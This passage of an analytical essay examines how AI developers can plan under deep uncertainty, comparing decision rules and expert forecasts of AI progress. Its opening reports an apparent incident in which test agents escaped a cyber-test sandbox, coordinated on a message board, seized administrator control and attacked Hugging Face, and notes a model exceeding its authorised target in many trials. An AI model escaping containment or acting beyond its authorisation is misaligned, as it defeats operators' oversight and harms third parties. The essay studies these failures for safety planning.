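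The warnings before the breach are the first evidence for an ordinary security failure. After the alert of 27 June, on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July, after an internal service had failed, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and made repairs, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started their message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, points to gaps in monitoring and governance.

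OpenAI's lessons partly support this view. Its report says that groups of agents do not fundamentally change how computer intrusion works, and that it remains vital to give each program only the access it needs, separate systems and check identities properly. The company had also run the tests without defences that it uses in its products. Preliminary experiments after the attack suggested that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. A developer measuring a model's full hacking ability has to turn off the filter that blocks hacking, but it can still run a monitor that reports attempts to leave the test.

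The ordinary-failure view better explains why this attack succeeded. If staff had stopped the run in June and kept the tests closed until they understood the message board, the July attack would probably not have happened. That decision didn't require a new theory of AI behaviour, because staff would have had reason enough to stop if a human intruder had gained administrator control of an internal service. The new-threat view better explains why another attempt was likely. A stronger sandbox would have contained the agents without changing what they had learned in training, and they would have kept looking for another way out whenever a task was impossible.

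A developer that accepts only one of these accounts will fix only half of the problem. If it improves security alone, every sandbox remains under constant attack from inside. A developer that relies on better training instead needs that training to work every time.

OpenAI has since built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without the safeguards used in products, and GPT-6 Astra in none. If the result holds up, a more capable model can also be better behaved, so a developer needs to measure ability and conduct separately. But OpenAI ran the test on its own models and designed it after seeing how these agents misbehaved, so a perfect score is weak evidence about behaviour that nobody has yet thought to test.

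## Deep uncertainty and the case against planning on one forecast

Even when developers have imagined a threat, they often can't say how likely it is. TEPCO's managers faced this problem in 2008, when they had a calculation of a 15.7-metre tsunami but no agreed way to decide how seriously to take it.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how much each outcome matters. The team behind the AI assistant described earlier could face all three problems. Its members may disagree about whether better code-writing helps thieves more than it helps the firms they rob. They may not know how likely a skilled gang is to use the assistant this year. They may also disagree about how many students they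 would lock out to stop one stalker.

Risk with known odds is much easier to handle than deep uncertainty. A casino can't predict where the roulette ball will land, but it knows the odds of every slot and can set payouts to make a profit. Under ignorance, people can't even list the possible outcomes. Before anyone had seen AI agents leave notes for one another, a planner at OpenAI could hardly have estimated the chance that 700 of them would join an attack.

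Some writers treat ignorance as the most extreme form of deep uncertainty. A planner can test a plan against a future whose probability is unknown, but not against one that nobody has described. Planners can partly address this by preparing for consequences instead of causes. For example, measures designed to keep reactors cool after a terrorist attack might have saved Fukushima Daiichi when the tsunami hit.

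### Predict, then act

The usual way to plan is to predict first and then act. Analysts assign probabilities to the likely futures and recommend the plan with the best average result. The alternative is to start with a proposed plan, test it under many different assumptions to find the ones that make it fail, and only then debate how likely those assumptions are.

This alternative grew partly out of a dispute at RAND, an American research organisation that was investing heavily in computer simulations of combat in the early 1980s. Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and a British task force set sail a few days later. Everyone knew which forces would fight, and the model builders had plenty of time to run their simulations before the ships arrived. Colleagues who distrusted the simulations challenged them to predict the battle. The model builders declined, saying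 their models were only for "insight". Robert Lempert recalls in Scientia's *Dr Robert Lempert* that nobody was quite sure what this meant. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

Steve Bankes, also at RAND, later proposed an answer called exploratory modelling. Analysts use a model to work out what would follow from each of many sets of assumptions, without treating any one set as true. A British planner could have asked which ships the fleet would lose if Argentina's anti-ship missiles worked better than expected, as they did, and whether a different mix of ships would cope. The story explains why the idea appealed to RAND's analysts, but it doesn't show that exploratory modelling would have saved any ships.

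Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, explains more clearly how the two approaches differ. Before choosing a plan, planners have to list the options, divide the future into possible states, and work out what each option would lead to in each state. Helgeson calls this structuring the decision. Decision theorists have concentrated on the next step, choosing an option, where the standard rule is to maximise expected utility, the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Helgeson suggests that the deeper the uncertainty, the more of the difficulty lies in the structuring.

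One of Helgeson's examples is a simplified study of Boston's reservoirs. The study began with the existing reservoirs and a target, a 95 percent chance of fully meeting demand in any given year. A model of rainfall and temperature then showed which climates would make the reservoirs miss the target. These climates fill one side of a line on a graph, so the city only needs to know how likely the climate is to cross that line. A planner who predicts first would instead order a detailed forecast of the local climate and then look for options that suit it.

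The drawback of this simplicity is that "too dry" covers both a climate in which the reservoirs are 90 percent reliable and one in which they are 30 percent reliable. A city would respond to these very differently.

The AI assistant's developer can apply the same method to its plan to patch jailbreaks daily. In the earlier example, daily patching made an attacker spend 140 hours searching for jailbreaks. If better tools cut each search from seven hours to 15 minutes, the total falls to five hours and daily patching is almost no obstacle. The developer can ask whether 15-minute searches are believable, and what it would do if they became possible, without having to forecast next year's average search time.

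### The argument and its premises

The case against planning on one forecast starts from the premise that the best plan depends on how likely each threat is. Suppose a developer can run a filter for $1 million a year, or the filter plus human reviewers for $4 million a year. If a skilled gang attacks, it causes $20 million of damage when the filter runs alone and none when reviewers are added.

| Plan | Cost if no gang attacks | Cost if a gang attacks | Average cost if the chance is 5% | Average cost if the chance is 40% |
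|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | $1m | $21m | $2m | $9m |
| Filter and reviewers | $4m | $4m | $4m | $4m |

If the probability of an attack is p, the filter alone costs an average of 1 + 20p million dollars. This equals the $4 million cost of reviewers when p is 15 percent, so the filter alone is cheaper on average only if p is below 15 percent.

The second premise is that no set of probabilities is both reliable and shared. Lempert and colleagues point out that people who know which assumptions favour which policy will choose probabilities that support the policy they already want. A sales director might estimate 5 percent and a security chief 40 percent, and both could be sincere. When the attackers are human, the probability also depends on the plan. A gang that learns the assistant has no reviewers is more likely to use it, so a decision to go without reviewers may make an earlier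 estimate wrong.

The third premise is that a plan tuned to one set of probabilities can do very badly under another. If the developer accepts the 5 percent estimate and the gang attacks, the developer pays $21 million instead of $4 million. In a real case, most forecasts of the Channel Tunnel's passenger numbers left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by the ferries. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than forecast, and the error badly damaged the project's finances.

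Lempert and colleagues conclude from these premises that planners should compare plans across many futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. The decision rules in the next section define "reasonably well". The premises show that relying on one forecast is dangerous, but the conclusion also assumes that some plan does reasonably well in most futures and that the futures compared include one close to the real one. If the developer can afford only the filter, it can learn which assumptions the filter depends on by comparing futures, but it will have no other plan to choose.

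Lempert and colleagues recommend using as varied a set of futures as the evidence allows. They cite 74 commentators who, in 1893, predicted for a press association what American life would be like in the 1990s. One foresaw that most businesses would communicate by electric transmissions, and another thought three hours would be a long day's work. Nobody in 1893 could have known which to believe. A plan that worked under all 74 descriptions would have had a better chance than one built on any single essay, though 74 people of the same period probably shared some mistakes.

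### Objections

Many decision theorists would reply that a reasoner can always assign a probability. If a manager says she has no idea whether a gang will attack, we can offer her bets at different odds, and at some point she will switch from betting against an attack to betting on one. But this gives only her personal estimate, which may be wrong and which her colleagues may not accept. She also doesn't need an exact estimate to decide whether to hire the reviewers. If she wants the lowest average cost, she only has to judge whether the chance of an attack is at least 15 percent, not whether it is 20 or 60 percent.

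Lempert and colleagues therefore suggest that anyone who uses probabilities should ask how different they would have to be to change the conclusion. Analysts did something similar when the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal programme that backs insurers after very large terrorist attacks. They simulated the cost of the programme and its alternatives under several thousand combinations of 17 uncertain assumptions. On average, the existing programme cost taxpayers no more than the alternatives unless a large attack was much more likely than estimates at the time and later Congresses also refused to compensate uninsured owners. Members who disagreed about the chance of an attack could therefore still support the same policy, and many thought it unlikely that both conditions would hold.

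A harder objection is that choosing which futures to consider implicitly assigns them probabilities. Lempert and colleagues count a future as plausible if no available information refutes it, but that leaves far too many to simulate, so somebody has to set limits. Helgeson describes studies in which experts choose the highest and lowest value for each uncertain factor. The wider a factor's range, the more likely the analysis is to identify it as one of the conditions that decide whether a plan fails. If the assistant's developer assumes that finding a jailbreak takes between five and ten hours, it has in effect assigned zero probability to someone finding one in 15 minutes.

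The results can also mislead readers. If a plan works in 900 of 1,000 simulated futures, many will conclude that it has a 90 percent chance of working, but that share depends on which futures the analysts chose to simulate.

This objection is largely correct, because comparing many futures reduces the number of probability judgements but does not eliminate them. The best reply is that limits are easier to challenge than a full set of probabilities. If the developer has published its limits and the reasons for them, a critic who thinks 15 minutes is possible can add it and rerun the comparison.

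Helgeson also worries that an analysis which starts from one plan is biased. The Boston study divided climates according to whether the existing reservoirs would cope, and that division may be of little use for judging a new pipeline. Analysts can address this by repeating the exercise with other plans as the starting point, if they have time. But a company will usually start with the plan that management already favours, and the deadline may arrive before anybody examines a second, so it is worth starting with at least two.

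Some forecasts are accurate enough to be useful, and ignoring them is wasteful. The AI assistant's developer can probably predict September's rise in homework questions from earlier years, so it doesn't need to prepare for every conceivable number of students. Critics of planning on one forecast mostly accept this. Lempert and colleagues say that evidence can sometimes lead scientists to agree on probabilities, such as those for how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, while the future cost of clean technology remains open. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, says that predictive models are powerful but break down when there are many options, the system is complex and the uncertainties are hard to express as probabilities, which is when leaders most need help.

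Popper also warns that analysts may respond to a weak forecast by adding detail. A model of Ukrainian farming might separate wheat from rye and buckwheat and divide the country into several climate zones, which makes it look more accurate without improving its accuracy. He adds that doubts tend to disappear as a report moves up an organisation, because senior people receive a summary that doesn't show how unreliable the report's sources were. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that advice based on predictions can also undermine public trust when conditions are this uncertain.

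### How far AI forecasters agree

Forecasts of AI progress are a good test of the second premise because many developers and governments would like to plan around them. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

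These halves match the two parts of the definition of deep uncertainty, that the parties cannot agree and that analysts do not know. A developer who could identify the best expert on the panel could set aside the disagreement but would still have to plan around that expert's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues also report that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

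The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's survey of April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected the agreement by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

Someone who gave both of the median expert's answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 percent, or 40 percent, so 2050 is not the year by which AGI is as likely as not. The definition of AGI is also demanding, since the system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

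The AI Futures Project, another forecasting group, predicts when an automated coder will arrive, which is an AI system that can take over all of an AI company's programming. An automated coder could arrive long before AGI, because a system could replace every programmer and still be mediocre at other work, such as law. The coding forecast is much more relevant to the assistant's developer, which is worried about ransomware. Experts' expectation of AGI around 2050 is therefore a poor reason for the developer to delay its safeguards.

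Even the Forecasting Research Institute has mislabelled one of its own survey results. Its first report gave a 23 percent probability that AI would progress rapidly by 2030. In a comment under the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a reader pointed out that the survey had not asked for a probability. It had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best described the state of AI, and their average answer was 23 percent. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still give that answer if they expected about a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid". The Institute corrected the wording.

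### How resolved forecasts did

Forecasts for 2050 can't be scored yet, but some shorter-term ones can. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, some superforecasters and some experts in particular fields, about dangers including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well overall on the 38 near-term questions that had answers by mid-2025.

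A developer therefore can't settle a disagreement between these groups by assuming that either the better forecasters or the specialists are right. Equal performance doesn't show that either group was accurate. The questions also covered at most about three years, and success over that period is weak evidence about a forecast for 25 years ahead.

On the Hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming-contest questions, the panel forecast a score of 14 percent for AI models, and a model scored 33 percent. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute takes recent benchmark results as a sign that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. But the forecast and the score may refer to different sets of problems, and a model can score higher because its set was easier. The comparison gives reason to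 suspect that the experts were too cautious, but it can't show by how much.

If experts do tend to err in the same direction, taking the middle of their forecasts won't remove the error. A developer should then also test its plan against faster progress than the typical expert expects. The evidence here supports the second premise for long-range forecasts of AI, because experts disagree about them and they haven't been well tested, but it doesn't support ignoring every forecast about AI.

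### When one forecast is enough

Developers can plan on one forecast when every credible estimate leads to the same decision. For example, reviewers might be worthwhile only if the chance of a gang attack is at least 15 percent. If the sales director thinks the chance is 2 percent and the security chief thinks it is 10, they don't need to agree on a number, because both estimates are too low to justify reviewers. This doesn't hold if an attack would bankrupt the company, because average cost is then the wrong measure.

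If credible estimates fall on both sides of the dividing line, a single forecast needs a good record on the same kind of question, over a similar length of time and in similar conditions. The prediction of September's homework traffic may have such a record, but a prediction of next year's attacks is much less likely to, because attackers will respond to what the developer does.

A forecast with a poor record can still be good enough to plan on if the developer can correct a mistake before it does serious harm. For example, the developer of an AI assistant can guess how many reviewers it needs and hire more within weeks if the guess is too low. But it can't take back published model weights, so it should not rely on the median expert's date for AGI when deciding whether to publish them.

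## Robustness and the decision rules that express it

The usual advice to a developer that can't trust a single forecast is to choose a robust plan. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, calls a decision robust if its outcome is satisfactory despite large errors in the information behind it. He lists robust statistics, robust control, robust economics and other methods that define "robust" differently. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, ask whether robustness means being insensitive to what happens, reducing regret or avoiding very bad outcomes. People with the same facts can choose different plans depending on which of these they want.

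### Three plans in three futures

Suppose the developer of the AI assistant described earlier is choosing among three plans. The first, tuned safeguards, consists of refusal training and a filter built for the threat the developer forecast, which is novices who ask outright for ransomware. The second, broad safeguards, adds another filter, which screens whole conversations, and staff who look for other kinds of misuse. The third, restricted access, limits the assistant to customers whose identity and business the developer has checked.

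The losses in this table are invented. They put harm to other people, the cost of the safeguards and the value of lost legitimate use on one scale, and lower is better.

| Plan | Forecast holds | Attackers adapt | Abilities jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned safeguards | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| Broad safeguards | 6 | 8 | 18 |
| Restricted access | 12 | 12 | 13 |

Attackers may learn to get around the ransomware filter. The assistant's abilities may also jump if, for example, somebody publishes a tool that lets it finish weeks of work in two days.

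Each plan is best in one future, so the choice between them depends on the decision rule. A plan with losses of 7, 9 and 20 would be worse than broad safeguards in every future, and none of the rules below would favour it. McPhail and colleagues point out that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on the measure of robustness if one of them does better in every scenario. The developer should therefore discard such plans before arguing about rules.

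### Expected loss and break-even odds

Write L(d, s) for the loss from plan d in future s, and p(s) for the probability of that future. The most familiar rule is to choose the plan with the smallest expected loss:

expected loss of d = the sum, over all futures s, of p(s) × L(d, s)

If the developer puts the odds of the three futures at 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the results are:

- Tuned: 0.80 × 2 + 0.15 × 12 + 0.05 × 30 = 4.9
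- Broad: 0.80 × 6 + 0.15 × 8 + 0.05 × 18 = 6.9
- Restricted: 0.80 × 12 + 0.15 × 12 + 0.05 × 13 = 12.05

Tuned safeguards are better by a comfortable margin. The main objection is that people may dispute the odds, so the developer should find the odds at which the options would be equally good, as in the earlier choice about hiring reviewers.

For simplicity, suppose attackers will not adapt, so either the forecast holds or abilities jump, and let p be the chance of a jump. The expected losses are then 2 + 28p for tuned safeguards, 6 + 12p for broad safeguards and 12 + p for restricted access. Tuned and broad safeguards have equal losses when 16p = 4, or p = 25 percent, and broad safeguards and restricted access do when 11p = 6, or p is about 55 percent. Tuned safeguards are therefore best when p is below 25 percent, broad safeguards when it is between 25 and about 55 percent, and restricted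 access when it is higher.

With all three futures back in the table, restricted access has the smallest expected loss only if the chance of a jump is above 44 percent, whatever the odds of the other two. Anyone who recommends it on grounds of expected loss is therefore claiming that the chance is that high, and colleagues can challenge that claim.

Another objection is that an average counts one loss of 30 as no worse than thirty losses of 1. If a loss of 30 would ruin the company, the developer can count it as 80 instead. This raises the expected loss of tuned safeguards to 7.4 and makes broad safeguards the better choice, but the developer then has to justify the 80 as well as the odds.

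### Preparing for the worst case

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule in the 1940s that needs no odds. As in the example of the guard and the thief, the choice is the plan with the smallest worst case:

worst case of d = max over s of L(d, s)

The worst cases are 30 for tuned safeguards, 18 for broad safeguards and 13 for restricted access, so the developer restricts access.

The main complaint about Wald's rule is that it is overcautious. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, imagines a stranger who leaves four envelopes on a doorstep and lets the finder open one. One envelope holds either $201 or $202. Another holds either $2 or one of five sums between about $100,000 and $500 million. Wald's rule selects the first because its worst case is $201, while the other's is $2. In the loss table, restricted access has a loss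 10 higher than tuned safeguards if the forecast holds, and the rule still selects it even if the chance of a jump is one in a million.

A single future in which every plan does badly can also determine the choice. Suppose the developer adds a fourth future, in which somebody steals the model's weights, with losses of 50 for tuned safeguards, 50 for broad safeguards and 51 for restricted access. The rule now ranks restricted access last because its worst-case loss is one unit larger. It ranks tuned and broad safeguards equally, although they differ a great deal in the other three futures.

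It is reasonable to predict the worst case when an adaptive adversary moves second. This reasoning doesn't apply to the table's column for a jump in abilities, because nobody times such a jump to hurt this developer. Planning for the worst case also makes sense when one outcome is so bad that no saving elsewhere could make up for it.

Hurwicz's optimism-pessimism rule takes a weighted average of each plan's best and worst cases, with a weight that the decision-maker chooses. Each of the three plans in the table has its best result when the forecast holds and its worst in a jump. A weight of w on the worst case therefore gives the same formulas as a chance w of a jump, and broad safeguards rank first for any weight between 25 and about 55 percent.

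### Regret and the list of alternatives

Regret measures how much worse a plan turned out than the best plan available in the same future:

regret of d in s = L(d, s) − the smallest loss that any plan has in s

The smallest losses in the three futures are 2, 8 and 13. Under the minimax regret rule, which L. J. Savage described in 1951, the developer chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The last column of this table shows what happens if a fourth plan, withdrawing the assistant from sale, becomes available.

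| Plan | Forecast holds | Attackers adapt | Abilities jump | Largest regret | Largest regret with withdrawal as an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned safeguards | 0 | 4 | 17 | 17 | 28 |
| Broad safeguards | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| Restricted access | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 11 |

Broad safeguards are the best of the original three plans under the regret rule. The future with stolen weights, which upset the worst-case rule, would not change this result, because the regrets in that future are only 0, 0 and 1. They are this small because regret does not include losses that no available plan could have prevented.

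The rule's weakness is that adding a plan can change its choice between the others. Suppose the developer also considers withdrawal, which has a loss of 2 in a jump and 40 in each of the other two cases. Its largest regret is 38, so the developer won't choose it. But it lowers the best available loss in a jump from 13 to 2, which adds 11 to every other plan's regret there. The rule now selects restricted access instead of broad safeguards, although neither plan's losses have changed. A manager who wanted restricted access could therefore get it by proposing withdrawal, even if nobody intended to carry it out.

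Defenders can reply that the list of available plans should matter. If the developer really could have withdrawn the assistant and lost only 2, a loss of 18 does look worse than it did when the best alternative was a loss of 13. This is a fair answer if the developer would seriously consider every plan on the list. But someone could still pad the list with other plans, so the developer should settle it before anybody calculates regret.

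### Losses that are good enough

Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations make decisions, observed that they often look for an option that meets their requirements instead of the best one. This is satisficing. One version, Starr's domain criterion, favours the plan that stays within a limit in the largest share of futures:

score of d = the share of futures s in which L(d, s) ≤ limit

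With a limit of 15, restricted access passes in all three futures and the other two plans pass in two. With a limit of 10, broad safeguards pass in two futures, tuned safeguards in one and restricted access in none. With a limit of 5, only tuned safeguards pass in any future. The developer can therefore make any of the three plans rank first by choosing the limit.

Ben-Haim sees this as a strength, because the right choice ought to depend on what the decision-maker needs. His example is a stockbroker who advertises that he maximises his clients' wealth but boasts at the end of the year that he beat other brokers. He only needed to beat them, and a strategy that aims for that may differ from one that aims to make the most money.

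However, the rule is crude because it treats a narrow miss the same as a large one and counts every future equally. At a limit of 12.5, restricted access misses by 0.5 in a jump and tuned safeguards miss by 17.5, yet all three plans tie because each passes in two of the three futures.

These faults matter less if the limit is imposed from outside, for example by a law, a fixed budget or an insurer's condition. McPhail and colleagues give the example of a city's water supply, which has to meet demand. If the developer picked the limit itself, it should publish results for several limits so readers can see where the choice changes.

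### Odds that may be somewhat wrong

Developers often have some idea of the odds without trusting them completely. Distributionally robust optimisation lets the odds vary within a stated range and judges each plan by its expected loss under the least favourable odds in that range:

robust expected loss of d = max over q in Q of the sum, over s, of q(s) × L(d, s)

Here Q is the set of odds that the developer is prepared to consider. Suppose the developer starts from odds of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 and allows up to 0.20 of probability to move to each plan's worst future. For all three plans, the most damaging change moves 0.20 from "forecast holds" to "abilities jump", so the odds become 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25. The expected losses are then 10.5 for tuned safeguards, 9.3 for broad safeguards and 12.25 for restricted access, so broad safeguards are the best choice under this rule.

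Somebody had to choose the 0.20, but in this example the choice doesn't need to be precise. Moving an amount m of probability from a plan's best case to its worst raises its expected loss by m times the gap between the two losses, which is 28m for tuned safeguards, 12m for broad safeguards and m for restricted access. Broad safeguards are best for any m between 0.125 and about 0.47. A developer who thinks its odds could be off by somewhere between 15 and 40 percentage points can therefore choose broad safeguards without a more exact estimate.

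When m is zero, the rule is the ordinary expected-loss rule. When m is 0.95, all the probability can move to a jump, and the rule becomes Wald's. By setting m, the developer chooses how far to distrust its own forecast, but the rule covers only futures already in the table.

### How wrong an estimate can be

Info-gap decision theory, which Ben-Haim developed, reverses the question. Instead of asking how bad the loss could be within a given range of error, it asks how large the error could be before the loss became unacceptable. Let u be an uncertain quantity, ũ the best estimate of it, and r the largest acceptable loss. The robustness radius of a plan is the distance from the estimate within which the plan always meets the requirement:

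robustness of d = the largest α such that L(d, u) ≤ r for every u within α of ũ

In the two-future version of the example, the developer estimates a 5 percent chance of a jump and wants an expected loss of at most 10. Tuned safeguards have an expected loss of 2 + 28u, where u is the chance of a jump, so they meet the limit until u reaches about 28.6 percent. Their radius is the distance from the estimate to that point, 23.6 percentage points. Broad safeguards meet the limit up to 33.3 percent, so their radius is 28.3 points. Restricted access exceeds the limit even if the estimate is exactly right. The developer chooses broad safeguards because they have the largest radius. With a limit of 8, it would choose tuned safeguards, whose radius would be 16.4 points, compared with 11.7 for broad safeguards.

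Sniedovich's criticism is that this search begins at an estimate that may be badly wrong and stops at the first failure. Suppose the developer expects 100 serious attacks a month and is choosing between two teams of reviewers. A small team keeps losses acceptable between 40 and 160 attacks, and a large team does so between 50 and 1,000. (Below its lower limit, each team costs more than it is worth.) The small team has a radius of 60 and the large team a radius of 50, so the small team ranks higher under info-gap theory, although the large one copes with a far wider range. With an estimate of 300, the small team would fail at once and the large team would have a radius of 250.

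Sniedovich concludes that info-gap theory is unsuitable for severe uncertainty, and he repeats the criticism in *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012). McPhail and colleagues leave the theory out of their comparison for the same reason, and add that it assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor. Sprenger, whom Sniedovich (2011) quotes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, notes that the way an analyst measures distance from the estimate is also likely to affect the outcome. For example, an error of 50 attacks is the same as an error of 50 percent when the estimate is 100 attacks, but not when it is 300.

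Ben-Haim (2010), answering common questions about the theory, denies that it is only local. He says the analyst considers wider and wider ranges around the estimate, usually with no upper limit, rather than drawing one boundary. The analyst then finds how wide the ranges can get before a plan fails. He grants that a different best guess will usually change the decision, but says that using a guess as a starting point doesn't mean believing it.

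This answers the charge that info-gap theory assumes small errors, but it doesn't solve the problem of the two teams, because the expansion for the large team still stops at 50 attacks and leaves out its success at 500. The method works well when plans fail in only one direction. In the example with the jump, broad safeguards meet the limit of 10 at every probability where tuned safeguards do, so they are at least as likely to succeed whatever the true odds. Ben-Haim cites theorems that establish such a link between robustness and the probability of success under particular conditions, which the two teams don't satisfy.

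Sniedovich and Ben-Haim also disagree about whether info-gap theory is just a special case of Wald's rule. Sniedovich proves that it is. He lets the decision-maker choose both a plan and a distance α. The reward is α if the plan meets the requirement everywhere within that distance, and zero otherwise. Choosing the largest worst-case reward then gives the info-gap answer. Ben-Haim replies that people who apply Wald's rule to the original losses can choose differently. Suppose the developer believes the chance of a jump could be as high as 60 percent. Expected losses at that extreme are 18.8, 13.2 and 12.6, so Wald's rule favours restricted access. With a limit of 10 on expected loss, info-gap theory still favours broad safeguards. Both men are right, because Sniedovich's proof applies Wald's rule to a reward he constructed, while Ben-Haim applies it to the losses a developer would suffer.

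### Where the disagreement comes from

McPhail and colleagues break the calculation of robustness into three steps. The analyst chooses what to measure (the loss itself, the regret, or whether the plan passes), then which futures to count, and finally how to combine the results into one number. Two rules are most likely to rank plans differently when they make different choices at these steps and the order of the plans changes from one future to another, as it does in the loss table.

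| Rule | What it measures | Futures that count | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Loss | All, weighted by the odds | Tuned |
| Smallest worst case | Loss | The worst for each plan | Restricted |
| Smallest maximum regret | Regret | The one with the most regret | Broad |
| Limit of 15 | Pass or fail | All, equally | Restricted |
| Limit of 10 | Pass or fail | All, equally | Broad |
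| Distributionally robust, 0.20 | Loss | All, with odds tilted against the plan | Broad |

In real cases, the rules often disagree less. McPhail and colleagues cite a study by Lempert and Collins in which expected utility, a precautionary rule and a regret-based rule gave similar results. In another comparison they cite, two measures of regret tended to agree, although the choice of measure could significantly affect which option came out best.

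### A climate policy that changed with the rule

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, compared decision rules on a much larger problem. They built 100 models of the climate and the economy by combining five scenarios for population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two assumptions about when large-scale removal of carbon dioxide becomes feasible, and five estimates of the damage from warming. They calculated the best path of emission cuts for each model, then measured the regret of every path in every model.

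The path with the smallest maximum regret reached zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. The path that maximised expected welfare, with every model treated as equally likely, reached zero nearly thirty years later. On the minimax-regret path, peak warming averaged 2.2°C across the models and never exceeded 2.6°C. Across all the paths, peak warming averaged 2.6°C and reached 5°C.

The minimax regret rule favours fast cuts because emitting too much carbon can cause far more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes more than the ideal amount caused about four times as much regret, on average, as emitting 500 billion tonnes less, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high. The worst cases came mostly from models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth. The rule depends only on these cases, whereas averaging over the 100 models dilutes them.

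But Rennels and colleagues changed more than the rule. They also picked the path with the smallest average regret from the same 100 paths, and it too reached zero in 2050. If all models count equally, ranking paths by average regret is the same as ranking them by average welfare, because the best achievable welfare in each model doesn't depend on the path being evaluated. In the loss table, with equal odds, the plans' average losses are 14.67, 10.67 and 12.33, and their average regrets are 7, 3 and 4.67. Each plan's average regret is 7.67 lower than its average loss, so the order stays the same.

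Among the 100 candidate paths, the one with the highest expected welfare also reaches zero in 2050. The later date comes from an extra path that the researchers calculated for all the models together and did not include among the candidates. The thirty-year difference therefore combines the effect of the rule with the effect of having an extra path to choose from. This comparison doesn't show whether the two rules would give different dates if both could choose from every possible path.

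The results also depend on which models are included. Rennels and colleagues used five estimates of climate damage, but both of their models of the cost of cutting emissions came from the same earlier model, and they acknowledge that this limited how much cost uncertainty they could explore. Including a future in which rapid cuts prove extremely expensive could increase the regret of the fast path. Their paths also don't change in response to what people learn later.

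### Choosing a rule for an AI decision

McPhail and colleagues match rules to decisions by asking whether there is a firm requirement, how severe failure would be and whether overspending is a concern. They had water supply and flood protection in mind, but the same questions are useful for AI systems.

Minimising expected loss suits decisions that a developer makes often, can easily reverse and has records for. One example is how strictly to filter homework questions about computer viruses. Each mistake is small, the effects average out over thousands of students, and the developer can tell from next month's complaints whether the setting was wrong. If the records are sound but the mix of users may change, the developer can use distributionally robust optimisation, which lets the odds vary by a stated amount.

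Minimax regret suits decisions about how much to spend on safeguards, where spending too much and spending too little are both mistakes. McPhail and colleagues recommend regret for a water company that worries about building expensive capacity it won't need. A developer deciding whether to hire a large team of reviewers has the same worry. The developer should compare only plans it could afford and would be willing to carry out.

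A loss limit suits a developer that has an obligation it can't trade against profit, such as a condition in a licence or a maximum rate of harmful answers in a contract with a hospital, because doing far better than required in one future doesn't excuse a breach in another. When a plan relies on a measurement that may be off, the robustness radius shows how far off it can be before the plan fails. If the measurement is the seven hours that an expert needed to defeat one system's biological safeguards, the radius shows how much faster attackers could become before that happens. The developer should also test values far from the measurement, since the radius doesn't show what happens there.

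The worst-case rule is best kept for irreversible decisions that could kill many people. Publishing the weights of a model that gives real help with biological weapons is the clearest case. Even then, if the list of futures includes every imaginable disaster, the rule will either forbid every release or, where all plans fail equally, give no guidance.

A developer can use several rules together. *How robust is a robust policy?*, which applied five measures of robustness to European energy policy, recommends this because each measure emphasises a different aspect of a policy. Counting how many rules favour each plan would be a mistake, though, because the count depends on which rules someone chose to include. It is more useful to identify the judgement that leads the rules to favour different plans. In the loss table, the choice between broad safeguards and restricted access depends largely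 on whether the developer, and the people it might harm, could bear a loss of 18 if abilities jump.

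## Scenarios and the search for futures that break a plan

A decision rule can only compare plans in the futures that somebody has listed. The three futures in the loss table came from a guess about what might matter, and a developer who guesses badly will get a poor answer from any rule. Planners can try to improve the list by writing a few detailed stories about what might happen, or by having a computer simulate thousands of futures and search for the conditions under which a plan fails.

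### Scenarios, forecasts and worst cases

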